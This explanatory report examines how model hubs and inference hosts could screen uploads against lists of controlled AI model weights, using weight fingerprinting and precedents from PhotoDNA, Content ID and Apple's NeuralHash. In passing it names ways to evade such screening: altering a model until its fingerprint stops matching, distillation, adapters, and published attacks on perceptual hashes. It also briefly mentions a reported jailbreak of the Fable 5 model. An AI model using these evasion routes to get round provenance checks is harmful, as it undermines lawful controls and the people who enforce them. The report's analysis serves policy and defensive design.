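# Screening model hubs and cloud hosts for copies and derivatives of controlled AI models

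## What would it mean to screen models at hubs and cloud hosts?

Model screening is a possible way to enforce a ban on particular AI models. A platform that stores or runs models for other people would compare each one with a government's list of restricted models and stop or report any matches. Social media companies already look for known images of child abuse in this way, and YouTube looks for copyrighted music and video. No model platform has announced such a system, but companies and researchers have already built most of the parts for other purposes.

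Screening would mean comparing models' weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training. Weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable hardware, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer. Here, a controlled model is one whose weights some people may not hold, share or run under a law, a licence order or an international agreement.

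Two kinds of business handle other people's model weights in bulk: model hubs and inference hosts. A model hub is a site where users upload and download model files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five hubs: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. An inference host runs models on its own machines and sells access to the outputs, so customers can send prompts and get answers without handling the weights. Some hosts offer a fixed catalogue, while others let customers bring their own files, and there would be most to screen at the latter. People can also self-host, which means running a model on hardware they own or rent, with no platform offering it as a service. Neither a hub nor an inference host can then check anything.

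### Copies and derivatives

An identical copy of a listed file is easy to find. A computer reduces the file to a short code, called an exact hash, and looks the code up. But changing one bit of the file changes the code completely, so exact hashing misses even slightly modified copies, as *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. (Much of the work on screening models comes from efforts to combat child sexual abuse material, or CSAM.) People modify models all the time, and five kinds of derivative matter here.

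A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on new examples. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 partly on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a small add-on file that adjusts a base model. A user with twenty photographs and a home computer can make one that lets an image generator produce a particular face. A merge combines the weights of several models, usually through some form of weighted average. A hobbyist might merge a fine-tune that is good at code with one that is good at fiction.

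A quantised copy stores the same weights at lower precision to save space. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, uses a quantised version of the small model Mistral-7B that takes up 4.4 gigabytes, while a model of that size normally needs about 15. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs. For example, a start-up might collect a million answers from a large system and train a small one to imitate them.

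These derivatives differ in how much evidence they leave for a screener to find. Fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies still contain the parent's weights in altered form. An adapter file holds only the changes, so a screener can compare little of it with the parent until someone combines the two. Distillation passes no weights from parent to child, and Bin Adil and Aamir state that inspecting weights cannot reveal it.

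Hubs cannot rely on labels either. Hugging Face gives uploaders a field for naming the base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parent model. Most of those omissions are surely innocent, but someone uploading a controlled model would have a reason to leave out its parent.

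### One upload, from list to decision

Suppose a thief leaks the weights of Heron, a fictional language model, and a government then makes it illegal to share them. A user fine-tunes Heron, quantises the result and uploads it to a hub as "quiet-river-v2", leaving the base-model field blank.

Screening starts with a reference list, prepared before the upload. The authority, or Heron's developer acting for it, computes a fingerprint of the original, a compact measurement of the model that is meant to survive later modification. In modelDNA, one fingerprint takes about 1.5 megabytes, and the reference set of 37 foundation models takes 57 megabytes. The list does not need to contain any weights, so the authority could send it to every hub without giving anyone the model itself. The authority would still have to consider who receives the list, because a person with both the fingerprint and the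 matching software can keep altering a model until it no longer matches.

When quiet-river-v2 arrives, the hub uses modelDNA to take its fingerprint without reading the whole file. modelDNA samples the weights at fixed positions, which are the same for any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads between 100 and 300 megabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no specialised chip.

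Next the hub scores the new fingerprint's similarity to each entry on the list. A score is hard to interpret on its own because unrelated models also resemble one another to some extent. Bin Adil and Aamir recall a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between internal statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied any derivation, and people argued about the number for days before they saw it beside the figure for unrelated pairs, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. modelDNA therefore prints the figure for unrelated pairs next to every score. It then sorts the result into one of eight verdicts, including exact copy, quantised copy, fine-tune, likely merge and no match. It reports a positive match only at an estimated probability of 0.90 or more, and labels the evidence suggestive between 0.50 and 0.90. For example, it might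 identify quiet-river-v2 as a fine-tune of Heron with an estimated probability of 0.97.

A person now reviews the match. The uploader may hold a licence, or the resemblance may be innocent. If Heron's developer had itself started from an open model, every other fine-tune of that model would look somewhat like Heron. A mild version of this problem occurs in modelDNA when a fine-tune matches two closely related releases of Mistral-7B equally well, and the tool then reports a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. They describe positive results as weights being "statistically consistent with derivation", which leaves any accusation to others.

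Last, the platform can block the file, restrict it to approved users, or report it to the authority, with or without taking it down. A careful hub would also recheck the models it already stores whenever the list grows, because people may have uploaded Heron derivatives before Heron was listed. An inference host could follow the same steps when a customer loads weights onto its machines, and would block a model by refusing to run it.

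### Why enforcers look to platforms

Screening at a hub is attractive because so many people use the same site. In September 2026, Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, with over 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors. An authority could not practically reach those people one by one, but a change to one company's upload process would reach all of them, at least for as long as they kept using the site.

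Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that although developers create models, distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how accessible they are. They searched the major platforms for terms commonly associated with sexual deepfakes and found over 29,000 models on Civitai, a hub for image generators, and Hugging Face. They acknowledge that a search term does not prove what a model is for, so the figure is better evidence of how many models pass through the two sites than of how many are abusive.

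The number of models also makes screening look very difficult. Siddiq and colleagues counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and judged manual review impractical, with thousands more arriving each day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls it intractable, with current methods and infrastructure, to work out the ancestry of every model on a hub. That would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and the comparisons would have to continue indefinitely.

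Screening against a list is a much smaller task, because the hub has to compare each upload only with the listed models. Growth from 2.1 million models in January to 3 million in early September is a net gain of around 4,000 a day. At two minutes each, fingerprinting them would take about 130 machine-hours a day, which six ordinary computers could handle running full-time. Checking the existing 3 million would take about 100,000 machine-hours, or six weeks on a hundred computers. These are rough estimates and could be off by a lot, because the two-minute figure is for a fairly small language model and the largest models would take longer. Even so, the computing required does not look large enough to rule out screening.

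The other difficulties that Casper and colleagues list do apply here. Methods built for a single parent model work poorly on merged models, most methods miss distilled models, and few work when someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

### Who has suggested or built what

The five-step procedure above combines pieces that different people have proposed or built, mostly without controlled models in mind, and none of them describes the whole procedure.

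A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, deals with models that people specialise to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate images (NCII). In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) observe that platforms can already find such images with perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when a picture is slightly altered, but that nothing equivalent exists for a model made to produce intimate images of a particular victim. This is about as close as the literature comes to calling for a model equivalent of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for matching abuse images.

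Mai and colleagues see two uses for a model fingerprint. It could link a derivative to its parent, so that a platform could remove a problematic parent and make further abusive versions harder to produce. It could also let a platform recognise a malicious model after somebody has altered it, as the quiet-river example requires. But they present fingerprinting as an open problem. They write that nobody has studied how reliable these fingerprints are at scale, and that an early family of techniques, which relied on specially crafted inputs, proved unreliable and easy to get around. They argue for research and say explicitly that they are not proposing legal reform, so their paper is not a call for mandatory screening.

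*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) approaches the subject from platform governance, with case studies of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. Its central observation is that an AI model is unusually hard to moderate because it can contain content, as a file does, and is also an open-ended tool. List-matching avoids part of that difficulty because it only identifies which model a file came from, not what anyone will do with it. It therefore suits a ban on a named model far better than a ban on a harmful use.

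The matching software was developed for commercial purposes. In 2026 Cisco released the open-source Model Provenance Kit, which can check a model against a database of about 150 base models. Cisco built it to help companies find out what they were deploying, whether the licence allowed it, and which other systems might be affected by a security incident. Casper and colleagues also mention licence enforcement as a use for ancestry tests. The software would need little change to check models against a database of controlled models instead, but its error rates could be different when people are trying to evade it.

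A narrow version of the scheme is already running in child protection. The non-profit Thorn collects progress reports from AI companies, and *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) presents the results for April 2024 to April 2025. Civitai reported that when it verifies a user's report of an abusive model, it removes the model and adds it to an internal hashlist. The site then automatically blocks new uploads of the same model and searches its existing collection every day. Civitai said it had prevented 380 uploads of models optimised to produce abuse material. Invoke, an image-generation service, blocks models on a hashlist that Thorn maintains, and reported that no user of its hosted service had ever tried to upload one. Thorn did not audit any of these figures. This version has the list, the upload check, the human verification and the block, but its matching is weak. Kale and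 colleagues describe building such lists from cryptographic hashes, which would miss quiet-river-v2.

A platform could also test what an upload has been adapted to do, which doesn't require a list. MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a technique, developed with Thorn, that examines a model's internal workings without generating any images. It correctly identified every abuse-specialised variant in its test. For abusive models, this may well work better than matching, since it can catch a model that nobody has reported yet. It would help less with a model that a government controls because of who made it or how capable it is, since that model may not have been specialised for anything.

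None of the laws that Mai and colleagues review, in England and Wales or in the United States, requires platforms to compare uploaded weights with a list. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a generator intended for child sexual abuse images, and the Online Safety Act 2023 obliges platforms to take proportionate measures against illegal content, but neither prescribes model matching. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 comes closer, since it gives a platform 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image and requires reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but this means copies of the image, not of a model.

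## Which model weights are controlled, and by whom?

Very few weights are under any legal control as of early December 2026. For 22 months the United States had a rule covering the largest closed models, but it never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. In June 2026 it restricted two Anthropic models by letter, but backed down on at least one of them within three weeks. Proposals to restrict Chinese models that anyone can download have not been adopted. Britain bans one kind of model, image generators intended for making child sexual abuse material.

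A reference list would have a different effect in each of these areas. When closed weights leak, few people have them at first, and a hub might keep it that way for a while by blocking early uploads. When a government restricts weights that a developer has already published, thousands of people may have copies, so screening can make the model less convenient to get but not scarce. When a model is illegal because of what somebody made it to do, knowing which model it was derived from does little to establish that it is illegal, since people can turn a lawful model into an illegal one.

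### Closed weights that leak

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It was a quantised copy of a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. No government had restricted the model, so any response was up to the company, and the chief executive only suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

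A year later the US government tried to control weights as a class. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its officials reasoned that a thief could copy a model's weights and send them anywhere in the world at once, so they wanted to allow the most advanced American models to be stored abroad only under strict security.

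American export law sorts goods and technology into numbered classes, and the rule added class 4E091 for model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the bureau used this count as a proxy for how capable a model is. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, the count included fine-tuning and other later training but not data collection. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could use an exception, with security conditions if they stored the weights outside that group.

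A hub alone could not have applied this threshold to an upload. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 400 billion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 42 trillion tokens. A hub can count the weights in a file, but the file does not show how many tokens went into training. The hub would therefore have needed a list of named models, which the rule did not obviously provide. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to do it, so somebody would still have had to compile those separate decisions into a list.

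Published weights were not controlled, so an open-weight model needed no licence, however large it was. ArentFox Schiff also points out that 4E091 excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled. A screener would have had to remove closed models from its list as open models grew, even though nobody had released those closed models.

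This raises the question of whether a thief could free a model from control by posting its weights. The regulation's guidelines for approved data centres exempt "intentional publication" of weights, according to the text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. That wording protects a developer who chooses to publish but seems to exclude a thief. Any future control would need to make the same distinction clearly, because otherwise leaking a model's weights would release them from control.

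For models made abroad using advanced chips under US jurisdiction, 4E091 also covered derivatives modified by fine-tuning, quantisation "or other techniques". If it had covered the fictional Heron, it would also have covered a foreign user's quantised fine-tune of Heron. The text does not name distillation. Training a small model on Heron's answers would usually take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule probably did not cover such a model, and a weight fingerprint would not detect it either.

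Under a further limit, approved foreign data centres could fine-tune a controlled model only if that took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model right at the threshold. A platform could check this much more easily from records of computer use than from the finished weights.

The rule's nearest equivalent to screening by cloud companies was a warning sign. If a customer from outside the partner group rented computers to train a 4E091 model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. The security conditions, such as keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave them, were meant to prevent theft and would not have helped anyone find stolen weights.

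### How 4E091 disappeared

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it. The text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to decide how much of it to follow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Federal Register document that also confirms the government never enforced the rule. Most of the new rule is about chips, including remote access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the bureau removed 4E091 but kept some of the old rule's provisions on chips. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026),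 published in an investor newsletter, lists the other deletions, including the provision on foreign-made weights, the warning sign for cloud companies and the regulatory definition of "model weights".

American export law therefore no longer lists a class of controlled weights. The government might still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did five months before the repeal.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

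On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for failing to comply.

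Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night but left its other models available. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Blocking a country's internet addresses is fairly easy, but it wouldn't have been enough because the restriction covered a Canadian working in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Toronto.

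The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and had sent the letter when that failed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which turned up minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that account, and the official offered no technical evidence that outsiders could check.

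By 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) discussed the episode in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the department had reversed its decision to restrict Fable 5. They call the restriction the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model, which fits with nobody having enforced the Diffusion Rule. They also write that the administration extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

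Lawyers still disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. Fable 5 customers typed in prompts and got answers back, while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet. The bureau also took the view that a foreigner using software on an American server received no export, provided the person could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, Anthropic does not seem to have been exporting anything.

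The government's position has some merit. If officials worry about what a model can help people do, a foreign user can get much of that help through a chat window without having access to the weights. But that is more a reason to change the law than to read the old law differently. Even the Diffusion Rule, which was far broader in most respects, added no restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces. The November 2026 rule narrows the old exception for remote access but, in Wiley's reading, does not entirely overturn it. It does this by requiring licences for chips going to certain data centres, so it does not directly settle how the law treats sending a prompt to a model.

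Whether access to a model counts as an export would affect how much screening has to cover. If only moving the weights counts, a leaked copy on an inference host is a problem mainly when somebody uploads or downloads it. If access counts too, the host may be breaking the law every time a foreign customer gets an answer. But fingerprints would not have helped Anthropic in June, because it already knew which models it was running and needed to know who was using them.

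### Published weights that a government restricts later

American officials have also worried about American companies using open-weight models that Chinese developers give away, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) on a study that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor were adopting such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

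The chairs recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. That plan would not require hubs to remove anything. Contractors would need to find out whether their own software contained a Chinese model or a derivative of one, which is much closer to what Cisco built its provenance kit to do.

Other proposals go further, such as putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. The list fits this problem poorly because it restricts what Americans send to a company, while an American who downloads Qwen is receiving something. The department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. In June 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a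 permissive licence for anyone to download and run. A listing might make an American hub more reluctant to give the company an account or technical support, but it does not by itself make the published file illegal.

Another proposal would make American hosts liable for offering Chinese models. Of the proposals for these models, this one would lead most directly to screening, because it would give hubs and inference hosts their own reason to look for matches. The law would have to specify which derivatives it covers. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Qwen. An American hub might have to block all three if liability extended to every derivative, but if it covered only the original files, the hub could host a copy of Qwen that a user had briefly fine-tuned without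 being liable.

A government could choose a rule in between, such as covering a derivative only when its maker has done little to change the original model. The limit could be numerical, like the 25% figure in the Diffusion Rule. But a hub would have trouble telling from an upload how much work the maker had done, since a lot of training can change the weights only slightly and a crude edit can change them a lot.

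Industry has opposed broad restrictions in an open letter, and researchers have opposed them too. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the case at some length, although they mainly criticize the June order and the wider policy of denying American technology to rivals. They argue that when Washington cuts off access to a model overnight, foreign customers learn not to depend on American AI and turn to models they can keep. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model as free of export control risk. Developers usually prepare a model for months, so the releases may not have been a reaction to the order, which could more plausibly explain the advertising.

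Their broader evidence is the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models. The Chinese share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, it suggests that a ban would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. A ban would also let foreign competitors keep using models that American companies had to give up.

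Khawam falls between the two camps, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A large hub is a plausible chokepoint for people who have not downloaded a model yet, but it cannot control the copies already on other people's machines.

No federal rule appears to have adopted any of these restrictions by early December 2026. The Commerce Department removed its only class of controlled weights the day before the House chairs published their recommendations.

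### Models that are illegal because of their purpose

The image-generator offence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 depends on the generator's intended use, regardless of who developed the underlying model or how much computing went into it. The bill, as introduced in February 2025, covered anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including programs and other electronic information. An adapter file small enough to email could therefore qualify.

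Suppose two people download the same open image model. One trains an adapter on photographs of their own pottery, and the other trains one on abuse images. Only the second adapter is illegal. The original model stays lawful even if a determined user could get an illegal image out of it, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

A reference list for this offence should therefore contain the specialised files but not the general models they were built from. If a hub listed a general model, it would flag everyone who had built on it, including the pottery adapter's owner. The matching software would also have to distinguish an abusive fine-tune from lawful fine-tunes of the same model, which is harder than recognising that they share a base model.

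Even a correct match may not settle whether a file is illegal. The case is easy for a quantised copy of an abuse generator, which has the same purpose as the original. But a hobbyist might merge a dozen models from a hub without knowing that one of them was built for abuse. The result would contain some of the illegal model's weights, and a reviewer would have to consider what the merged model does and what its maker knew. A match is a good reason for a hub to investigate, and it may well want to keep the file offline while it does.

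### What could go on a list today

For closed weights, a list would have to be voluntary. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could fingerprint its own models and give the fingerprints to hubs. Only the developer can do this before a leak, because nobody else has the files. A hub that found a match would be acting on the company's complaint about stolen property rather than an export classification. During the June order, a government list could have had two entries, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

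Published Chinese models would be the easiest to fingerprint, since anyone can download them. Hubs have no federal ban to enforce against these models, so for now a list of their fingerprints would be useful mainly to companies that want to know which models they are running. If Congress or the administration acted on the House chairs' recommendations, federal contractors would probably be the first to need such a list.

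Thorn and Civitai already have hashlists of abuse generators, and the British offence gives platforms a strong legal reason to use them. Adding a model fingerprint beside each exact hash would be a sensible next step, provided the fingerprint can distinguish these generators from the thousands of lawful models derived from the same parent models.

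## What do PhotoDNA and Content ID show about matching uploads against a list?

Large platforms have compared uploads with lists for almost twenty years, and the software works well enough that they run it on billions of files. Many of their mistakes would have happened even with better software. On YouTube, for example, companies have claimed footage they did not own, and Content ID cannot detect whether an uploader has a licence. A list of controlled models would have the same problems. Its matches would also be harder to check, because a person can compare two pictures by eye but not two files of weights.

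### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse even after someone has resized or compressed them. Microsoft has never published the full method, but outsiders have worked out most of it from papers, a presentation and leaked code.

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, describes the steps PhotoDNA likely follows. It converts an image to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes most of the detail, including most differences between an original and a compressed copy. It then covers the image with 36 overlapping squares, six across and six down, each six pixels wide. For each square, it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, and records the results as four numbers from 0 to 255. Together these form a code of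 144 numbers for the whole image.

To compare two images, the software usually takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root to get a distance. If all 144 numbers differed by 10, the distance would be 120. A platform counts two images as the same if the distance is below a threshold. There seems to be no official threshold, so each user of the software has to choose one.

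A loose threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more unrelated pictures. Steinebach altered 2,000 photographs and found that a threshold between 150 and 175 recognised about 99% of the compressed or resized copies with no false matches. Cropping reduced recognition much more. At a threshold of 175, trimming nine rows and columns from a 400-pixel image cut the share recognised to 56%, and trimming 19 cut it to zero.

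Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the much-quoted claim that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion to a 2019 report in which Farid did not explain where the number came from. They also compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities with one another. At a threshold of 150, one pair of clearly different pictures matched, and at 175, 32 pairs did. Photographs without people produced no false matches.

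The 202,599 pictures make about 20 billion pairs, so one false match is an error rate of about one in 20 billion, which seems close to the old claim. But a platform compares every upload with the entire list, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. Against a million listed pictures of faces, that rate would mean roughly one wrongly matched upload in 20,000, and the looser threshold would give about one in 600. The first figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false match, and many real uploads contain no faces. Still, a platform that handles millions of photographs a day would need people to check the matches. A list of controlled models might have only a few dozen entries, so its length would add much less to the chance of a false match.

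Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found that, at a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24% of the pairs that should have matched, a far higher rate than Steinebach found. Part of the gap probably comes from their broader definition of a match, which includes separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) showed that people can alter pictures to escape detection or cause false matches.

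Child protection organisations compile the lists. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, an assessor looks at every image that analysts find and grades its severity, and a separate team checks the assessments, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The hashes then go to companies, which can search for the images without holding them.

American law does not require companies to search. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that a company that becomes aware of such an image must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse. The company may also suspend the user's account, and an innocent user can then spend a long time trying to get it back. Farid wrote in the IWF's 2021 annual report that NCMEC was receiving tens of millions of reports a year and that the vast majority began with a PhotoDNA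 match.

### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID, launched in 2007, works from a list that rights holders supply. A record company or film studio delivers a reference file, such as a song, and YouTube turns it into a fingerprint and compares it with users' uploads. When the software finds a match, it automatically makes a claim on the video. The rights holder chooses in advance whether YouTube will block the video, track how many people watch it, or pay the rights holder the video's advertising revenue, and the choice can differ by country. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* describes taking the revenue as the most common choice for music.

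Suppose a pianist uploads a home recording of a Chopin waltz, and it draws a copyright claim because it matches a record company's reference file. The pianist can dispute the claim, and the company then has 30 days to release it, reinstate it or request the video's removal. If the company does nothing, the claim lapses. If it reinstates the claim, the pianist can appeal, which gives the company seven days to release the claim or file a legal removal request. That request can take the video down and put a copyright strike on the pianist's channel. The pianist's last option is a counter-notification, which gives the company ten business days to show that it has gone to court.

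Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. Those who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

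Neither the 0.51% nor its product with the uploaders' success rate, about 0.35%, is a reliable estimate of how many claims were wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant fails to answer in time, so some of those claims may have been valid. Many people also never dispute a wrong claim, and these figures don't distinguish undisputed wrong claims from correct ones. The pianist, for example, may be losing only a few cents of advertising revenue, may not understand copyright law, or may not want to risk a strike.

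Critics made this point as soon as YouTube began publishing the numbers. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that unhappy users cannot protest by leaving, because YouTube has no real competitor. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the first set of figures as proof that the system blocks lawful material. The figures prove that this happens, but not how often. To measure that, somebody would have to check a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones, or upload material whose copyright status they already knew.

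Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, took the second approach and uploaded several thousand videos in private mode. They judged the technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it. YouTube's best-known failure fits that criticism. A news channel submitted a broadcast containing public domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it. The software had matched the footage correctly, but the news channel had no right to claim it.

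YouTube warns that a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, so it limits who may submit reference files. In 2025 only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID. Anyone can use the public removal request form, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of those requests to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that a company got a singer's recording of a Bulgarian folk song taken down, although the song was in the public domain, and later withdrew its claim.

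The authority that maintains a model list would need similar control over new entries. If a developer had built a listed model on somebody else's open weights, the entry could cause the same trouble as the news channel's broadcast, so the authority would have to ask which models a new one was built from before listing it.

### Apple's plan to match photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known abuse images in people's iCloud photos. The phone would do the matching, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year, and it did not need a near-perfect hash to make that claim.

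Apple's main safeguard was to ignore isolated matches. Apple would not be able to decrypt an account's matching photographs until there were about 30 of them. In Apple's test, NeuralHash wrongly matched three out of 100 million ordinary images, according to *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*. Apple then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with a million photographs would average one false match, and the chance of it having 30 would be far below one in a trillion.

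Apple planned two more checks for accounts that passed the threshold. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, a second, independent hash would recheck the matches, mainly to catch innocent pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. A person would then look at reduced versions of the pictures before Apple reported anyone.

The second hash soon looked like a wise precaution, because people extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software that same month and researchers showed how to make an innocent picture produce the same hash as an unrelated one. Educated Guesswork argued that this changed little, since forgery and evasion were predictable and the only real surprise was that NeuralHash was already on people's devices.

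Later work gave a stronger reason to doubt the one-in-a-trillion figure. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on their unaltered celebrity photographs and found 12 pairs of different pictures with identical codes. They found the first pair after about 70,000 photographs, whereas an ideal code of that length would be expected to produce one after around 280 trillion. Apple reproduced their results.

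This matters because Apple's calculation is valid only if false matches are independent. A parent might have 5,000 photographs of the same child in similar poses, and if one falsely matched a listed image, others might well match too. Thirty false matches would still be very unlikely, and the second hash and the reviewer could still catch them. But nobody outside Apple could confirm a figure as small as one in a trillion.

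Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Many critics objected to a company searching people's own devices at all, however low the error rate. Screening at a hub avoids that objection because it examines only files that someone has chosen to upload to another company's computers.

But a hub could not copy Apple's threshold. People who collect abuse images tend to have many of them, so Apple could ignore the first 29 matches. Someone who shares a stolen model may upload only one file. The hub would have to act on a single match, which makes Apple's other two checks more important: a second fingerprint that measures something different, and a person who reviews the result.

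### How far the comparison holds for models

A PhotoDNA match nearly settles whether an upload is illegal. Listed abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and the few people who may hold them, such as police officers and the IWF's assessors, have no reason to post them on social media. A controlled model, however, may have many lawful holders. Under the repealed Diffusion Rule, for instance, a company based in a partner country could have received certain weights without a licence, while a company elsewhere would have needed one, so the same file could have been legal in one customer's account and illegal in another's.

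Content ID is a better precedent than PhotoDNA for models that some people may lawfully upload, because its claims can vary by country and uploaders can respond that they have permission. YouTube says it can't judge whether a licence is valid, so it leaves the uploader and the claimant to resolve the dispute. A government that licensed models would know who the licensees were and could tell the hubs. That would work well for large companies with verified accounts, but less well for an employee who uploads a licensed model under a personal username. Models built to generate abuse images are closer to the PhotoDNA case, since hardly anyone could have a lawful reason to upload one.

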